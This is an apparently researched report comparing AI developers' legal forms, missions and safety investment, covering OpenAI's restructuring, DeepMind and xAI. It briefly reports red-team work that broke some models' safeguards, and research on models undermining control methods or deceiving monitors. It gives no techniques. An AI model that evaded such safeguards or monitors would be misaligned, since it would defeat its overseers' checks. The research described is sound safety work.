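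| Group | Places in the index | Equally good or better combinations | Probability by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public benefit corporations | 1, 2 | 1 in 36 | 2.8% |
| Founders worried about AI risk, leaving out xAI | 1, 2, 3 | 1 in 84 | 1.2% |
| Founders worried about AI risk, including xAI | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 7 in 126 | 5.6% |
| American-owned | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 4 in 126 | 3.2% |
| Returned the Institute's survey | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 in 126 | 0.8% |

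If a group doesn't hold an unbroken run of top places, the method adds up its places. With xAI included, the mission group's total is 13. Four companies can fill four of the nine places in 126 ways, and seven of those give a total of 13 or less. Using scores instead of places lowers the result from 7 in 126 to 4 in 126, because the top three companies are so far ahead.

The 1 in 84 figure is hard to justify. Google DeepMind belongs in the mission group only if founders' beliefs count, and by that rule xAI belongs there too, which changes the figure to 7 in 126. If only stated purposes count, the mission group shrinks to Anthropic and OpenAI. Those are the same two companies as in the legal-form group, so the index does not distinguish mission from legal form as an explanation.

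The result is also fragile. In December 2025, when the index covered eight companies, the four in the broader mission group held the top four places, with xAI fourth. The probability of that ranking by chance is 1 in 70, or 1.4%. Seven months later, the corresponding probability was 5.6%, mostly because one company had fallen in the ranking.

These calculations treat the companies as independent, although Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If the two companies count as one case, eight cases remain, and the combined case has a 1 in 8 probability of ranking first by chance. That evidence is too weak to persuade anyone who doubts the link.

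### Disclosure and legal structure in the grades

The five companies that returned the Institute's survey took the top five places in the index. Returning the survey predicts a company's place better than its mission or legal form does.

Disclosure affects the grades in several ways. Taking part in the survey is one of the indicators, the answers give reviewers more to credit, and information sharing is a separate domain. xAI fell in the ranking in the first edition for which it did not return a survey. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. A developer could therefore earn a higher grade by answering more questions, without spending more on safety.

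Legal form also affects the grades directly, because one governance indicator is whether a company's structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit, and the Institute gives PBC status as an example. To that extent, Anthropic and OpenAI score well on safety because they are PBCs, and it is circular to use their scores as evidence that PBCs are safer.

The effect is probably small. Structure is one of four indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights it would determine a twenty-fourth of the overall score. Even if OpenAI received the top mark for structure and Google DeepMind received zero, the difference would contribute only about 0.18 points to OpenAI's 0.27-point lead. Dropping the governance domain and averaging the other letter grades gives Anthropic about 2.5, OpenAI 2.1, Google DeepMind 2.0 and Meta 1.0. The order stays the same, although OpenAI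 and Google DeepMind are almost level.

For the same reason, the overall score is a limited measure of investment in safety. If all indicators had equal weight, the one for technical safety research would also determine only a twenty-fourth of the score. A company could therefore double its safety research and barely change its score, or raise its score by publishing a whistleblowing policy and the instructions it gives its models.

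### Grades for existential safety

Existential safety is the domain most closely related to investment in preventing catastrophe. Its four indicators are a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of models used internally, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F.

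The order at the top therefore stays the same. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the three leading developers, and rated them above the rest only because of their research and their support for outsiders. These two activities are better evidence of investment than the overall score, since both usually require money and staff time.

The two public benefit corporations are only one step ahead of Google DeepMind on the letter scale, and six companies share the lowest grade despite very different records. Meta, which has nine safety publications, received the same F as Mistral, which has none. If xAI is counted in the mission group, 6 of the 126 possible groupings would look at least as favorable to mission as the actual one, a probability of 4.8%.

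Google DeepMind has a fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year to outside safety researchers. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the UK AI Security Institute's fund for alignment research. Anthropic runs a fellowship that pays researchers and has its staff supervise them for four months. The Future of Life Institute found no formal program to support outside safety researchers at the other six companies. On these figures, Google DeepMind, a conventional company, is at least as generous as OpenAI, but the amounts are small next to the hundreds of millions of dollars that Anthropic probably spends on safety computing each year.

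### Ratings of safety frameworks and safeguards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 24%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%. If the other ten are all conventional companies, a random ranking would have a 1 in 66 chance of placing Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two.

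Governance makes up a quarter of each score and accounts for much of the gap. It includes board oversight, audits and who makes decisions about risk, which a company with an unusual structure may find easier to document. The other three parts average 33% for OpenAI, 29% for Anthropic, and 23% for both Meta and Google DeepMind. On that average, Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks from 14 percentage points to six.

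Meta's framework scored slightly above Google DeepMind's, although Meta trails far behind in the AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta makes more explicit commitments on modeling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases that leave it free to decide later. They scored only written commitments, and they note that companies may do more or less than they promise. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the documentation it had promised.

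The frameworks are weak evidence of investment in safety because a few policy staff can write one. The scores also depend on which version of a policy was assessed. Stelling and colleagues used Anthropic's policy of May 2025, and the company has since weakened its pledge to pause development. The scores don't give much independent support to the AI Safety Index, because the index takes its framework indicators from SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues worked. The paper discloses that SaferAI also helped write G42's framework.

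Tests of the models themselves depend less on what companies disclose. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI reports trying to get four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It broke the safeguards on Google's and xAI's models for less than $300 each, but those on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held. This result favors the two public benefit corporations, Anthropic and OpenAI, but chance would produce the same split one time in six. Google's model was also older than the two that held, and strong safeguards may also reflect commercial motives.

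### Other differences between the developers

Country of ownership, like mission and legal form, separates the top of the index from the bottom. The five American-owned companies rank first to fourth and seventh, a result less likely to occur by chance than the broader mission group's ranking. All four developers outside the United States release model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) for anyone to download and modify.

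Release policy matters because a developer can't keep control of safeguards on a model that other people run. One indicator in the AI Safety Index measures whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training, which is much harder when the weights are public. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst in a separate comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents. A developer may therefore get poor ratings because it believes in open release, however much it spends on safety.

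Regulation shapes what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute cautions that Chinese developers may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their government expects them to follow official rules and standards. It also links recent framework updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. But regulation can't explain everything, because Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules.

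Size and revenue could also matter. Rich companies can more easily afford grants, outside testing and large research teams, but money alone does not produce a high rating. xAI lacks one, although SpaceX bought it at a valuation of about $250 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their revenue by selling access to their models, so customers' demand for reliability might help explain their good results on ordinary safety tests, but it explains less of their lead in research on catastrophic risk.

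Current leaders' beliefs may matter more than a founding purpose. Reviewers noticed that Meta paid more attention to the risks of advanced AI after a change in leadership, and its rank improved while its legal form and founding purpose stayed the same. Mistral's leaders have consistently played down such risks. Anthropic's founders still run the company, so its record can't show whether its mission would outlast them.

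Meta and Google DeepMind make the most useful comparison. Meta and DeepMind's parent company are both very large American companies with conventional legal forms that earn most of their money from advertising, but DeepMind's founders included people worried about advanced AI. Google DeepMind has a safety rating of 2.01, compared with Meta's 1.32, and has published 40 safety works, compared with Meta's nine. This suggests that founders' beliefs can affect investment in safety even without a special legal form. But DeepMind began as a research laboratory and Meta as a social network, so some of the gap in publications may come from DeepMind's stronger habit of publishing research.

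## OpenAI before and after its changes of legal form

Comparing Meta with Google DeepMind can't isolate one cause because the companies differ in too many ways. OpenAI has changed its legal form twice, so researchers can also compare it with its own past. It went from a nonprofit to a "capped-profit" company under nonprofit control in 2019, and then to a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. Sam Altman was chief executive before and after the 2025 change, so a new chief executive can't explain any shift in safety work at that point.

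### What each change altered

The original nonprofit had no shareholders, and Altman and Elon Musk were at first its only directors, according to Fan and Nguyen. Its backers intended to contribute $1 billion over time. Musk left the board in 2018 and stopped giving money, just as OpenAI's leaders were realizing how much the computing power for advanced models would cost.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in which investors and employees could hold stakes. The nonprofit's board governed the subsidiary. Each stake's returns were capped, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had raised its commitment to $13.75 billion by 2024, much of it in cloud computing instead of cash. Microsoft could receive up to half of OpenAI's returns until it had recovered part of its money, but it had no seat on the board.

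In October 2024, investors provided $6.6 billion on condition that OpenAI restructure. Two months later, OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation free of the nonprofit's control. In May 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and that October it replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26% of the shares and the right to more if the company's value rises far enough.

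Replacing the profit caps with shares changed how much the nonprofit and the investors could each receive. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps added up to $500 billion and the nonprofit received only what was left over. If OpenAI eventually returned $400 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, but a 26% stake would bring it $104 billion. If OpenAI returned $2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $1.5 trillion under the caps but only $520 billion from the stake. Shares therefore favor the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well and investors if it does extremely well. They also give investors a reason to push for growth past the point where the caps would have ended their returns.

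The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the restructuring under conditions announced by the Delaware Department of Justice. The Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation (PBC). On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This is stricter than Delaware's PBC statute, which requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests. A Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards or stop the release of a model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the Group's.

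OpenAI set up this committee in May 2024 to make recommendations on critical safety decisions. The Future of Life Institute records that it remains a committee of the Foundation and oversees safety practices across the organization, including the for-profit business. Its strongest power is to block a model's release. The conditions set no minimum for safety staff or computing power, but the committee could put indirect pressure on staffing by blocking a model that too few people had tested.

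### The attempt to remove Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. The board also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as its chair, and Brockman quit the same day. Altman and Brockman had been two of the six directors, along with Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

Within a day, investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return. On November 20 Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone. Altman and Brockman returned on November 22. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to join the new board, alongside Bret Taylor, a former chair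 of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and Microsoft had no vote to stop it. But employees could leave, and Microsoft had the money and computers to employ them. If everyone who signed the letter had left, the nonprofit would still have controlled OpenAI's models but would have had about 30 people to run and improve them. Employees had money at stake too. By February 2024 a deal valued OpenAI at $80 billion or more, nearly three times its value less than ten months earlier.

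The directors may have failed partly because they handled the dismissal badly. They gave a vague reason and appointed two interim chief executives in three days, and employees accused them of incompetence in their letter. A board with clear evidence and a successor ready might have kept more of the staff. Altman's victory was also incomplete at first. Neither he nor Brockman got a seat on the new board, although Altman later regained one.

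Directors could ask for a larger safety team without provoking a mass resignation. But they would still depend on the chief executive to hire the researchers and give them computing power, and after November 2023 it was clear that the staff and the main supplier would support him in a confrontation. The crisis also removed the directors most likely to ask, since Goldman reports that three who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) lost their seats. Legal control gave the nonprofit's board a veto, but the board could use it only if enough employees accepted the result.

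### Safety teams and departures

Most of the public evidence about OpenAI's safety teams dates from 2023 or later. It covers the end of the capped-profit period and the first year of the public benefit corporation, but includes little about the original nonprofit.

| Date | Legal form | What happened | OpenAI's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Capped-profit, nonprofit control | OpenAI created the Superalignment team | Controlling AI much more capable than people would need new methods |
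| May 2024 | Capped-profit, nonprofit control | OpenAI dissolved the team as both its leaders left | Other research teams would take on the work |
| By August 2024 | Capped-profit, nonprofit control | About 14 of 30 AGI safety staff had left, by a former employee's estimate | None for the departures; a spokesperson defended the company's safety record |
| February 2026 | PBC, nonprofit control | OpenAI ended its seven-person Mission Alignment team | A routine reorganization |
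| July 2026 | PBC, nonprofit control | OpenAI merged safety into research as the head of safety systems left | Safety staff would take part in decisions earlier |

The former employee was Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. He told Goldman that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained. His estimate leaves out anyone OpenAI hired in the meantime, so the group may have been larger than 16. Kokotajlo was also a critic of the company and had left four months before he gave the estimate. But Goldman names ten people who resigned, including Jan Leike and the co-founders Sutskever and John Schulman, so a loss of about 14 is plausible.

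Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned toward products, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By these accounts, the researchers chose to leave and OpenAI did not cut their jobs. Resignations and job cuts look the same in a headcount, but a company that funds safety jobs and can't keep people in them has a different problem from one that abolishes the jobs. The Superalignment team struggled to get the computing power OpenAI had promised it, which suggests that the company's own choices contributed to the departures.

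All of this happened while the nonprofit was in full control. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team seven months before it proposed to end that control and 17 months before it became a PBC. Nonprofit control therefore did not prevent the company's largest known loss of safety researchers, though it might have prevented a worse one. The nonprofit's board was also new after the crisis six months earlier, so its members' priorities may have mattered more than their powers.

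The changes since October 2025 look smaller. OpenAI ended its Mission Alignment team, whose job was to explain and promote the company's mission to employees and the public. The team's seven members, less than 0.2% of the workforce, moved to other roles. Under a narrow definition of safety work, ending the team only slightly reduced OpenAI's investment in safety.

The July 2026 merger affected many more people, but it changed whom they reported to, not necessarily their number. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, identifies Johannes Heidecke as the departing head of safety and Mia Glaese as the vice president for research and safety. Stan counts the merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

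A manager responsible for both safety and model development may neglect safety when a new model is late, but can also change how a model is trained, while the head of a separate safety team may only be able to request such changes. Glaese has also done safety research, including as a co-author of *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI gave similar reasons in 2024 and 2026 for spreading safety work among its researchers, and the departures of 2024 are a reason to check whether the work continues after such a change.

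### Signs of growth elsewhere

Thirty people working on AGI safety would have been about 4% of the roughly 700 people OpenAI employed in late 2023. To keep that share in March 2026, when it had a little over 4,000 employees, OpenAI would have needed about 170. Olson's count of about 200 safety staff that month would be enough if nearly all of them worked on catastrophic risk. McAleese's September 2025 count of 15 technical safety researchers is far below 170. OpenAI either rebuilt its safety staff in proportion to its growth or let their share fall sharply, depending on which count is more accurate.

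The Future of Life Institute's yearly count of OpenAI's publications peaked in 2024, despite the departures. But papers often appear months after the research is done, so some of the 2024 papers may be the work of people who had already resigned. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish about the risks of AGI.

OpenAI has continued to publish since becoming a PBC. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released data and code for measuring how well a monitor can catch misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning. That month OpenAI also launched a fellowship for outside safety researchers. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) lists severe misuse and the oversight of AI agents among the fellowship's priorities. Someone worried about catastrophe would choose these subjects, but neither the paper nor the fellowship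 shows how much OpenAI spends on them.

The company has also given outside testers more access. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, which it launched in 2023. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about the o3 model, OpenAI named the American and British government safety institutes and three private groups: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. All of these relationships began before OpenAI became a PBC.

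In November 2026, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce agreed to work inside OpenAI, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them or their successors. The team will look at training, tests and models in use within OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation.

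MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of groups in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

The pilot adds little to safety staffing, since Apollo's six people will contribute two person-years of work, about 1% of what 200 safety employees do in a year. Their independence matters more, because they can publish findings that OpenAI's managers might prefer to keep quiet. Legal form probably had little to do with the program. Mowshowitz writes that Altman made the promise in response to a similar one from Anthropic, so a rival's example seems to have led OpenAI to do more for safety.

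### The Foundation's $25 billion

The Foundation has not published how it will split its $25 billion commitment between curing diseases and "AI resilience". Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the AI resilience program, defines resilience in *Resilience in the age of AI* as reducing the risks of AI through society as a whole, including research institutes, public infrastructure and industry standards. He names four initial areas: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models.

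In March 2026 the Foundation's chair, Taylor, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. According to Zaremba, the resilience grants nearing completion in June totaled more than $130 million. *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) gives funding figures for Alzheimer's disease and for research on jobs and the economy. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced the grants for scientific data, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) covers the grants to local nonprofits.

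| Program | Announced in 2026 | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs and economic futures | May | $250 million |
| AI resilience | June | More than $130 million |
| Public data for health | September | More than $125 million |
| AI for Alzheimer's | April | $100 million |
| Community nonprofits | October | $50 million |

AI resilience makes up about a fifth of the money in these announcements. If its four areas received equal amounts, model safety would get about $33 million, or 5% of the total. The Foundation has not said how it will divide the money among the four areas, so model safety's share could be much higher or lower.

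The Foundation has paid out far less than it has pledged. It made about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organizations in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In December 2026, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid several hundred million dollars of that. The full $1 billion would be 4% of the $25 billion it pledged, and the community grants in the table fall outside that commitment. No published figure gives the amount paid for AI resilience alone.

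The Foundation is slow to pay partly because it has had little cash. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the Foundation began 2025 with only about $14 million in cash. Almost all its wealth is in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, worth about $167 billion at the end of that year. To pay the $25 billion, which is 15% of that value, the Foundation will have to sell shares, borrow or receive money from the company. If OpenAI's value fell, the Foundation would have less to give.

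Most of this giving doesn't count as safety investment in the sense used for staff and computing power. A grant for masks or air filters could save many lives in a pandemic that someone started with the help of AI, but it wouldn't make OpenAI's models less helpful to that person. Zaremba makes a similar distinction. OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on aligning AI with human intentions, but Zaremba, who told Heath that "there is no way to align fire," now regards alignment as only one part of the task.

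It is less clear whether grants for model safety should count as OpenAI's investment in safety. The Foundation wants to pay for independent testing, industry standards and alignment research. OpenAI can use the results on its own models, but so can every other developer, including those that spend nothing on safety research. The grants might also replace work that OpenAI would otherwise have paid for, in which case total spending would not increase. They could also make outside testers dependent on an organization that owns a quarter of a company they test.

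The commitment still results from legal form, because ordinary investors who owned the Foundation's shares would have no duty to spend the money on the public. But owning the shares also gives the nonprofit a financial interest in OpenAI's growth that it did not have in 2015. When the Safety and Security Committee considers stopping a release, it acts for a charity whose budget depends on OpenAI's share price.

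The company has its own billion-dollar commitment, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which offers people who protect essential services subsidized access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models, with training and support. The program could prevent serious harm, but it mostly helps others use OpenAI's products and does little to make its models safer. It may also cost OpenAI well under $1 billion if the company values the access at its usual prices.

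### Revenue growth and new rivals

OpenAI adopted each new form because it needed money to compete, and the same commercial pressure could also have reduced safety work directly. If the share of resources going to safety fell after a restructuring, the new form might have caused the fall, or investors might have demanded both the restructuring and the cut.

OpenAI's business was also growing quickly. ChatGPT gained more than 100 million users within two months of its launch in November 2022, and by November 2026 OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, according to EconoTimes. A company with that many customers needs more people to deal with abuse and faulty answers, whatever its legal form. Its total safety staff would grow, but the share working on catastrophic risk could shrink.

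OpenAI's accounts are hard to compare over time. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. They fell because OpenAI had moved its operations into the new subsidiary. Anyone measuring safety spending from the nonprofit's tax filings would therefore find a steep drop in the first year of the capped-profit form, even if every researcher had kept working.

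Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, which now compete with OpenAI for safety researchers, did not exist when it adopted the capped-profit form in 2019. Leike and Schulman's moves to Anthropic in 2024 reduced OpenAI's safety staff but not the industry's. In 2016, unhappy safety researchers would have had fewer places to go and might have stayed and complained. The rise in departures could therefore reflect better alternatives as well as worse conditions at OpenAI.

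A fairer test would compare OpenAI with a similar company that kept its legal form over the same years. Suppose safety researchers fell from 6% to 4% of research staff at OpenAI after a restructuring, and from 5% to 3% at a rival that had not restructured. The equal drops would make pressure on the whole industry a more likely cause than the restructuring. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind, the most obvious comparison, has published the yearly figures needed for this test.

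The PBC has also had little time to show its effects, and for most of its first year money was easy to raise. Raising money may now be getting harder, as OpenAI's revenue was flat for the two months to the end of November 2026 and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. If the company starts to cut costs, the Foundation's directors will have their first chance to protect safety teams from cuts that investors want.

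## Google DeepMind and xAI, which are run without a special legal form

To separate the effect of a founding mission from that of a legal form, we need to look at companies that have one without the other. Published staff counts don't cover Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines Lab, but there is more evidence on Google DeepMind and xAI. DeepMind's founders worried about advanced AI and tried for years, unsuccessfully, to get a legal structure that would protect their purpose. xAI was a benefit corporation for about 13 months and has shown little safety work from that period.

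Both companies are hard to classify. DeepMind counts as a mission company only if its founders' beliefs matter as well as its slogan. Musk said in 2023 that xAI would be a safer alternative to OpenAI, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). If that was a founding mission, xAI had both a mission and a special legal form for a year, and its record is evidence against both as predictors of safety investment.

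### DeepMind's sale terms and its bids for independence

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders asked for a limit on how its technology could be used and an outside board to oversee safety. The alignment researcher Alex Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who ran DeepMind, as saying that the agreement kept its technology out of military and intelligence work.

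That board met in August 2015 at SpaceX's headquarters, with Musk taking part, and never met again. Four months later Musk helped found OpenAI, which became DeepMind's rival. The founders had entrusted oversight to people who had no lasting duty to DeepMind and could compete with it. A nonprofit's board members can also resign, but the nonprofit has to replace them and keeps its legal powers.

The founders then tried to move DeepMind partly out of Google, into a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, refused, and the talks ended in 2021. With that structure, DeepMind might have looked much like OpenAI under nonprofit control. It is instead a rough example of what founders with similar worries achieve without a special legal form.

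Hassabis explained the change of approach to Sebastian Mallaby, whose biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*, came out in 2026. At first he wanted safeguards that did not depend on trusting Google. He came to think that a governance board would probably fail in a crisis, and that principles written years in advance would set the wrong limits. So he set out to earn influence inside the company that would give him a say whenever a safety question came up.

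Hassabis's view deserves some caution because he reached it after losing the negotiation. It also only partly fits the history of OpenAI, whose board did dismiss Sam Altman but could not keep him out. An executive who takes part in company decisions faces much the same pressures as a board and usually owns shares as well. The executive's influence also lasts only as long as the job.

### Safety research inside a conventional company

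Turner's career is evidence that safety research continued after Google bought DeepMind. He worked there as a research scientist until June 2026, twelve years after the sale. Shane Legg, the co-founder whose doctoral thesis discussed the dangers of machine superintelligence, was still there too, as chief AGI scientist. The company's safety framework had reached version 3.1, and it covers monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, a concern mainly for people who worry about losing control of AI.

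Broader counts show the same pattern. The Future of Life Institute lists more safety publications from Google DeepMind than from OpenAI, and McAleese estimates that Google DeepMind has twice as many technical safety staff. Google DeepMind did this work even though Google's charter did not require it.

It is harder to tell whether the safety effort has grown as fast as the company, because Google has published no yearly figures that would show this. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in 2023. The organization is now much larger than the one the founders sold, and many of its researchers never worked for the original company. If the number of safety researchers had stayed the same, their share of the staff would have fallen.

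The merged company still has many employees who want limits on what it does. In February 2026, about 250 people at Google DeepMind and Google Research signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any military deal that allowed mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without human control. In April, more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified AI work. These petitions concerned military ethics, and someone could sign one without thinking that AI might cause a catastrophe. But they show that employees were willing to press a conventional company about its principles, which is one way a founding mission could outlast a sale.

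### The Pentagon contract

Google turned the employees down. In February 2025, it had already dropped the promises in its AI principles not to build weapons or surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. Early in 2026, the Pentagon pressed AI developers to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused, and OpenAI signed an agreement that it said protected the limits Anthropic had wanted. Google signed its own agreement in April, reportedly with even fewer restrictions than OpenAI's.

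Turner had written a 25-page proposal with contract terms and an internal review body, and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Junior staff looked at it, but the senior staff never replied. Turner learned of the deal late at night from a group chat, and left on June 9. He concludes that DeepMind was an experiment in corporate governance that failed because it relied on people with good intentions to stand firm. He would prefer binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

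Hassabis defended the new principles in an interview, arguing that the world has become more dangerous and that companies need to work with governments to protect democratic values. He added that Google still requires the benefits of a project to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. The contract states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions. Google has also turned down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources.

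None of this measures safety investment. Turner does not allege that Google DeepMind cut its alignment staff or their computing power, and a company could sign the contract while expanding its safety team. The dispute bears on safety investment in only a couple of ways. The contract requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, which could undo some of the safety staff's work. At least one safety researcher also left over the dispute, and one departure is about 3% of McAleese's estimate of 30.

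The episode is better evidence about promises than about legal form. The sale agreement, a 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons and Google's own principles all supported restrictions, but together they did not produce a binding one when a powerful customer objected. A promise to spend a certain amount on safety would be vulnerable to the same pressure if it had no stronger backing. It is less certain whether a special legal form would have helped, since OpenAI also signed while a nonprofit controlled it.

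### Hassabis gives up the chief executive role

In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced on August 5, 2026 that Hassabis would become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Nolan (2026) described this as formalizing Hassabis's move away from daily management and toward long-term strategy and scientific uses of AI. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports to Pichai.

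The change came at a bad time for the company. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, that several leading researchers had left for competitors, and that Dean was leaving the same day to start a company with three colleagues. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, covered the same troubles a few days later. Some DeepMind employees saw Kavukcuoglu's title of senior vice president, rather than chief executive, as a further loss of influence within Google.

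Google presented the news differently. Pichai wrote that Hassabis was "stepping up", in a post that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced. A spokesperson told Axios that Hassabis's move and Dean's departure were unconnected. Google did not attribute the reorganization to delays, but Pichai told staff that the company had to "accelerate all this work".

Hassabis had relied on having a say in decisions to protect safety, and his role has now changed. As chairman he can still advise on safety, and he may have more time to do so. But a chairman who doesn't run daily operations has less say over which teams get new staff and computers, and those decisions determine safety investment. Legal control by a nonprofit would not have depended on one person's title in this way.

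There is no public report that Google DeepMind has reduced its safety work since August. Economic models of the AI race and the laboratory experiment on racing suggest that a developer is most likely to cut safety work when it has fallen behind. The coming year is therefore a better test of DeepMind's founding concern than the previous twelve months, during most of which Google's research was ahead of nearly everyone's.

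### xAI's 13 months as a benefit corporation

xAI's legal history is short and was partly hidden. The company incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit and amended its charter a month later to become a benefit corporation. It ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI nevertheless described itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation from November 2024, when it sued OpenAI, and did so again as late as May 2025. The public learned of the change that August, 15 months after it happened.

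The Decoder reported that xAI's legal form in Nevada required it to have an outsider assess its public impact every year and to publish a report on it, whereas a Delaware public benefit corporation reports less often and can keep its statement private. That duty would have produced one report, or at most two, over 13 months. If customers, investors or journalists had relied on these reports, they would have noticed sooner that the obligation had ended.

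| Period | Legal status | Public evidence on safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 to May 2024 | Benefit corporation | No safety publications and no staff count |
| May 2024 to February 2026 | Conventional corporation | A safety team of two or three for most of 2025; three senior leaders announce their exits in December 2025 |
| Since February 2026 | Subsidiary of SpaceX | The co-founder in charge of safety leaves; wider departures and layoffs |

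Only the first row bears on legal form, and it is nearly empty. The Future of Life Institute's list of safety publications starts in January 2023, so it covers the whole period, and it contains nothing from xAI. This is weak evidence, because xAI began with 12 founders and released its chatbot, Grok, only in November 2023. A company that small might have published nothing whatever its intentions. Without a staff count from those months, nobody can say whether safety work shrank after xAI gave up its special legal status. The evidence shows only that xAI had no sizable safety team afterward.

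### Safety staff at xAI before and after the SpaceX purchase

The best figures come from former employees. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as the use of Grok to build cyberweapons, had two or three members for most of 2025. Their sources said comparable teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Olson's count for March 2026 is also two or three, but it may rest on the same reporting, so it does not independently confirm the number.

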